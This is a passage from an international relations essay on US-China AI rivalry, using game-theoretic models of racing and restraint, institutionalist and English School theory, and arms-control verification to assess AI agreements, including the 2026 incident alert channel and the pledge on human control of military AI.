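The form of the accord also suggests company influence, because OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership eighteen months earlier. But a voluntary accord suited the White House too, because a president can sign one without asking Congress, and the Senate vote had shown how hard it was to pass an AI law that the industry liked. Companies can also leave a voluntary accord if they decide that its audits take too much time, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

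### Beijing's version

Abiri finds a similar argument in China. At a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo on 25 April 2025, President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi presents AI as both a contest and a danger, so we can't tell from his words alone which concern will decide policy.

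The rules for chatbots that China issued in July 2023 reflect both concerns. Regulators dropped draft requirements for blanket advance licensing and an unrealistic level of accuracy, which would have slowed companies down. They kept the rules that protected the Party, including security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri warns that evidence about motives is more circumstantial for China than for the United States, because Beijing makes policy behind closed doors.

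Relations between state and society also differ. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) describes an American model led by technology firms and investors, and a Chinese model led by the state, with some room for private innovation. Alibaba can ask for lighter rules, but it can't publicly campaign against the Party's candidate.

Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, explain Chinese policy through culture. They argue that a tradition of wise and powerful rulers gives the state authority to lead technological change, and that China's aims in AI are more about fulfilling its own ideals than dominating the world. This explanation fits the emphasis on domestic industry in Chinese plans, but it fits less well with a computer scientist's claim in *People's Daily*, quoted by Abiri, that AI is a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. A centuries-old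 tradition also does little to explain why regulators changed a draft between April and July 2023.

Chinese AI policy has changed direction more often than steadily tightening control would suggest. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to compare pairs of official directives on AI up to 2024. For the period since Xi took power, it found 1,147 cases in which one directive broadened another, 86 in which it narrowed it, and 18 outright reversals. A broader directive is not necessarily a more lenient one. Changes of direction appeared in 9.7 per cent of the national pairs but only 1.6 per cent of the provincial ones, which suggests that Beijing sets the direction and the provinces mostly follow.

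### Did the same pressure produce different policies?

To show that domestic politics filters outside pressure, a scholar needs cases in which the pressure was similar but the policies differed. The United States and China are not a very suitable pair, because only China faces American export controls on chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using models that need less computing power and hardware that complies with the controls. Any country short of chips might do the same, whatever its leaders believed.

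One country's politics also affect the other country. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao writes that Washington's approach has shifted from governing innovation towards strategic competition. If Chinese leaders agree, a speech written to win over American senators has become part of the outside pressure on China.

Countries caught between the United States and China offer a closer comparison. Tran examines South Korea, Singapore and India, and identifies three strategies for dealing with the rivalry: delaying commitments, siding with one power on only some issues, and mediating between competing standards. But these countries' positions also differ. South Korea hosts American troops and borders a hostile nuclear state, India has a disputed border with China, and Singapore faces neither threat.

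China's provinces come closer to sharing the same external pressure. Yet the proportion of AI directives that changed direction ranged from 0.5 per cent in Jilin to 15.5 per cent in Anhui. Rivalry with the United States can hardly explain a thirty-fold gap. The gap could reflect local industry or the ambitions of local officials. But provinces don't make foreign policy, so this is evidence about how a country carries out its AI policy, not whether it races.

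The best evidence comes from changes in US policy over time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, told federal agencies to assess and report on the risks of frontier models. The change of president is by far the most likely cause of the reversal, and the rules made it easy, since a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. As with chip exports, both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China but disagreed about how. This is close to what Rose would expect, which is that international pressure limits the choices leaders seriously consider and domestic politics decides among them.

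Trump's own change of course between January 2025 and September 2026 is harder to interpret. The president and the main rival were the same, but AI had become far more capable, which changed the danger he faced. He may have responded to it much as any other president would.

A fairer test would use a prediction made beforehand. Neoclassical realists expect domestic differences to matter less as a threat becomes clearer. Suppose American intelligence found convincing proof that China had begun a crash programme to build superintelligence. If a Republican and a Democratic president would then choose much the same policy, domestic politics would have been acting as a filter. If their policies still differed as sharply as Trump's and Biden's did in January 2025, Waltz's second image would be the better guide, because the kind of government in Washington would matter more than the pressure from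 Beijing.

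## Cooperation without a common authority

An American president of either party who wanted to slow AI development would probably want China to slow down too, and no court could hold either country to its promise. Realists expect such agreements to be rare and fragile. Institutionalists accept that states live under anarchy but expect more cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, grants that nations "dwell in perpetual anarchy" and asks why they manage arms control and tariff truces at some times but not others.

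Oye first checks whether the two sides have anything to gain from cooperating. A treaty can't help if both governments prefer an arms race to arms control, which he calls Deadlock, and it isn't needed if each would hold back whatever the other did. Institutionalist theory is about the situations in between, where both sides would gain from cooperation but each has a reason to cheat, or to fear that the other will.

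### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The hardest of these situations is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. Two states deciding whether to race might face the same problem. The payoffs are arbitrary, and each cell lists the first state's payoff first.

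| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First state races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, a state would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Here it would race anyway, because it would get 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. Trust is therefore not enough, and if the states meet only once, both will race and get 1 each.

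Now suppose they face this choice every year. Each holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Call the four payoffs *T* for racing alone (5), *R* for mutual restraint (3), *P* for a mutual race (1) and *S* for holding back alone (0). Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent restraint is worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*)

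A state that races now gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wP*, or

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, so cooperation can last if each state values next year at least half as much as this one. If racing alone paid 20 instead of 5, the threshold would be 17/19, or about 0.89. (With a prize of 20, the states could do even better by taking turns to cheat, but a decisive lead in AI is hardly something rivals could take in turns.)

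The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this reasoning famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another many times. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move (Axelrod 2000). It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, although the entrants knew the result of the first. Because Tit for Tat resumes cooperating once the other player does, it is easier to exploit than a threat of permanent retaliation. A player who alternates between racing and holding back against it gets alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, and steady restraint does at least as well only if *w* is at least two-thirds.

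Axelrod's best example comes from the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often stopped trying to kill each other. They shelled the same spot at the same hour each day so that everyone could keep clear. Each side could punish the other for breaking the truce, and both expected to be there the next day. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids, which soldiers could not fake. The men had no common authority and no reason to like each other, so the truces are good evidence that the prospect of future retaliation can sustain cooperation, though only on a very small scale.

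### Is an AI race a repeated game?

Axelrod calls the influence of expected later dealings "the shadow of the future". Oye points out that it encourages cooperation only if each round leaves later rounds largely unchanged. A government setting next year's military budget is in something like a repeated game, because it will face a similar choice the year after. Deciding whether to launch a surprise attack is closer to a game played once, because a successful attack would change all the government's later options.

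AI competition has so far mostly resembled the budgets. One country builds a large data centre or releases a better model, its lead lasts a few months, and each can respond to the other. A race to a superintelligence that could disarm every rival would resemble the surprise attack. Suppose that a state values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, and that each year there is a chance *q* that somebody gains a permanent lead and ends the game. The state then weights next year's payoff by 0.95(1 − *q*). Restraint can last up to a *q* of about 47 per cent if racing alone pays 5, but only up to 6 per cent if it pays 20. Officials who think superintelligence is near and decisive would expect both a higher payoff from racing alone and a higher *q*.

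Governments can make a single large gamble more like a repeated game by dividing it into steps. An agreement that limited each year's growth in computing power would give a cheat less to gain at any one time than a ten-year freeze on development, and each side could stop complying if the other did. Leaders' own prospects also affect cooperation. Oye expects politicians in their last term to care less about the future, and President Trump cannot be elected again.

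A long shadow of the future can also make war more likely, since a government that cares about the distant future has more reason to attack a rival that is growing stronger. Patience helps cooperation when later rounds resemble the present one, but not when one side expects to be much weaker by then.

In "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998), James Fearon described another difficulty. Before states can enforce an agreement they have to choose one, and the longer it will last, the more each state gains by holding out for better terms. Suppose a state is offered benefits of 4 a year and thinks it could get 6 a year by refusing for a year, during which it gets nothing. Over two years, accepting now is worth 8 and holding out is worth 6, but over ten years accepting is worth 40 and holding out is worth 54. If both sides reason like this, they may go years without an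 agreement that both want.

The terms of an agreement affect whether rival states will accept it. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is one of 43 on nuclear history's lessons for AI reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). A treaty that froze computing power at today's levels would similarly lock in an American advantage over China, which has far less computing power.

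### Who gains more?

The discussion so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco objected in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that states under anarchy also worry about their partners' gains, since a partner that grows faster may become a dangerous enemy. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more.

We can add this worry to the model by letting each state subtract *k* times its rival's payoff from its own. Racing alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing. Mutual restraint falls to 3 − 3*k* and a mutual race to 1 − *k*. The threshold becomes

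*w* ≥ (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*)

| *k* | Weight on the future needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

When *k* is 1, each state cares only about the gap between them. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then equally good, because both leave the gap at zero, so no ordinary degree of patience can sustain cooperation. A state with a *k* of 0.75 needs the same patience as one that ignores relative gains but could gain 20 by racing alone.

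Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry weakens quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose there are five equal states, and each compares itself with the average of its four rivals. When two of them make a deal, each partner's gain counts for only a quarter of the other's comparison, and both pull ahead of the remaining three. A state with a *k* of 1 then needs a weight of only 0.65.

Snidal's reply is less reassuring if the United States and China are the only serious competitors, because relative gains matter most between two states. On the other hand, Oye finds that cooperation generally becomes harder as the number of players grows. With only two, each can tell who cheated and retaliate against the cheater. Whether having only two competitors helps cooperation depends on what the governments fear. If they mostly fear losing control of AI, neither loses from an agreement that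 makes both safer, and *k*, their sensitivity to relative gains, should be low.

### What institutions do

Institutionalists use "institution" broadly, for sets of rules and practices as well as for organisations with a headquarters. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted much of realism, including the premise that states are self-interested, but argued that they would still want institutions because institutions make agreements easier to reach and keep. An institution usually can't punish a powerful state, but it can help other states find out when that state has cheated.

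Faster discovery of cheating makes cooperation much easier to sustain in the repeated game. If a cheater can race alone for *m* rounds before its rival notices, the condition for cooperation becomes *wᵐ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The table treats each round as a month and gives the largest whole number of months that cheating can stay hidden without becoming the better choice.

| Weight on next month | Racing alone pays 5 | Racing alone pays 20 |
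|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 months | 11 months |
| 0.97 | 22 months | 3 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 2 months |

An inspection every year would be enough for every row of the first column but for none of the second.

Discovering a breach helps only if both sides agree on what counts as one. Oye notes that during the détente of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate their agreement on basic principles. He adds that a government may be unable to respond in kind to a rival's actions, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own. Written definitions and regular meetings can reduce disagreement over what counts as a breach, but they do little about this internal resistance.

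Institutions also let states link issues. If China valued access to American chips and the United States valued inspections, they could trade one for the other, although neither concession would be worth making alone. Linking issues also gives each side more to lose by cheating.

Mearsheimer attacked the institutionalist view of cooperation in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argued that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and abandon them when those interests change, so institutions have little influence of their own. He also thought institutionalists had ignored relative gains, and that their theory worked better for trade than for security, where one successful deception can be fatal.

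Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin answered in 1995 that institutions can reflect the interests of powerful states and still affect what those states do. They argued that information is as useful in security as in trade, and that it can ease the fear of relative gains by showing each side what the other is getting. They also asked why governments would keep spending money and effort on institutions that did nothing. Their point about information is persuasive where a cheat needs a long time to do serious harm, but Mearsheimer has the stronger case where a cheat could win before anyone responded, as the 20 column suggests. An institution's effect is also difficult to measure, because states tend to join the agreements they already intended to keep.

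### The society of states

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar and leading member of the English School, gave a different account of order without government in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He distinguished a *system* of states, whose members have to take one another into account, from a *society* of states, whose members also recognise some common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. Members of a society agree, roughly, to respect one another's independence, keep their promises and limit violence.

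Bull's institutions are older and looser than Keohane's: diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the great powers and even war fought within limits. He thought great powers could contribute to order by managing their relations with one another, including by avoiding crises and controlling those that occur. Other states accept the great powers' special position more readily if the great powers take this duty seriously. Bull did not assume that they would, and his 1980 essay on the United States and the Soviet Union was called "The Great Irresponsibles?"

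The English School and institutionalism disagree about why states obey rules, and the disagreement is clearest when a state could gain by secretly breaking one. An institutionalist has little reason to expect obedience if nobody will ever find out. Bull would expect some obedience, because diplomats and officials who have followed a rule for years may come to regard it as binding.

Constructivists also think that rules can shape what states want. Wendt wanted to explain how states come to see one another as enemies, rivals or friends, the roles that define his three cultures of anarchy. Bull was less interested in how identities form. He described practices that had developed over centuries, and thought society, the struggle for power and ties between peoples were all present at once, in varying proportions. For Bull, two governments could regard each other as enemies and still share a rule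 about protecting ambassadors.

After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other at sea. Institutionalists can explain both measures by a common interest in avoiding an accidental war. Bull's theory adds a duty to other countries, which would also have suffered in such a war, but it is hard to prove that a sense of duty made any difference.

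### Lessons from arms control

States have repeatedly limited dangerous weapons without a government above them, mostly when they could count the weapons or had little use for them. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance, so the limits on offensive missiles covered launchers, which satellites could see. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile.

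The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors inside missile sites, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it.

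In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would be. This fits Oye's advice to look at the payoffs first. But Hatz also reviews Zaidi and Dafoe's study of 1944 to 1951, when shock at the atomic bomb briefly led serious people to consider putting it under international control. An alarming AI accident might have a similar effect, which would be a reason to draft agreements beforehand.

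### What could inspectors detect?

Inspectors could hardly keep track of AI software, because anyone who has a model can copy it in hours, but the equipment for training the largest models is much easier to find.

| What an agreement might limit | Possible evidence | How hard it would be to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, cooling equipment | Fairly easy |
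| Advanced chips | Factory records, serial numbers, visits | Harder, especially for chips already sold |
| The size of a training run | Records from the chips, checked by inspectors | Hard, and it needs new tools |
| Better algorithms | Staff interviews, defectors, spies | Very hard |
| Human control of weapons | Demonstrations, records of past operations | Very hard, since an update could remove it |

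In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training, and inspectors would later use the fingerprints to test whether the developer's account of the run was true. The method works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, a secret site with 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days. Inspectors would have more than five years to find it. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the same site could train an equivalent model in about 222 days by starting two years later. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or accept it gradually becoming ineffective, as the limits on launchers did when missiles began to carry more warheads.

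Inspections can also help spies. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding found that when the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Checking a training run could expose the methods a developer most wants to protect. Counting chips would reveal much less, so it is probably the easier place to begin.

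Simulated races give some idea of how people might behave under an agreement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions, between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Yet even when players had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another and were often deceptive. Theft of AI models or methods was among the most common events across all the games.

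The facilitators came to regard a guarantee that democratic and nondemocratic governments would both keep their autonomy as critical to success. This is close to Bull's rule that states respect one another's independence. It also addresses the fear that the winner will use its AI to rule the loser, which counting chips cannot address. The findings are the facilitators' own reflections on a game they run, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of how often real governments would cheat.

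### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and reached a truce in their trade war, but announced no agreement on AI safety.

The United States and China went further in 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides had agreed to set up the alert channel and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a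 memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

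Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

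Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope uncertain. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much narrower promise. Using a drone that chooses its own target might break the first version but not the second.

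The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. Oye described the same problem of definition in détente, and inspectors would have great trouble checking compliance with either version.

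The talks fit the English School fairly well. Through ordinary diplomacy, two great powers that distrust each other have accepted some responsibility for preventing a crisis. Institutionalists can point to the alert channel as a source of information. But Oye advises first checking whether either state had much to gain by refusing to cooperate. Both countries benefit from a warning about a runaway AI, and neither has to build fewer data centres to receive one. The military promise could require a greater sacrifice if weapons that wait for a human decision lose to weapons that don't.

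Neither government has yet accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, and they have not linked the issues on which they could exchange concessions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
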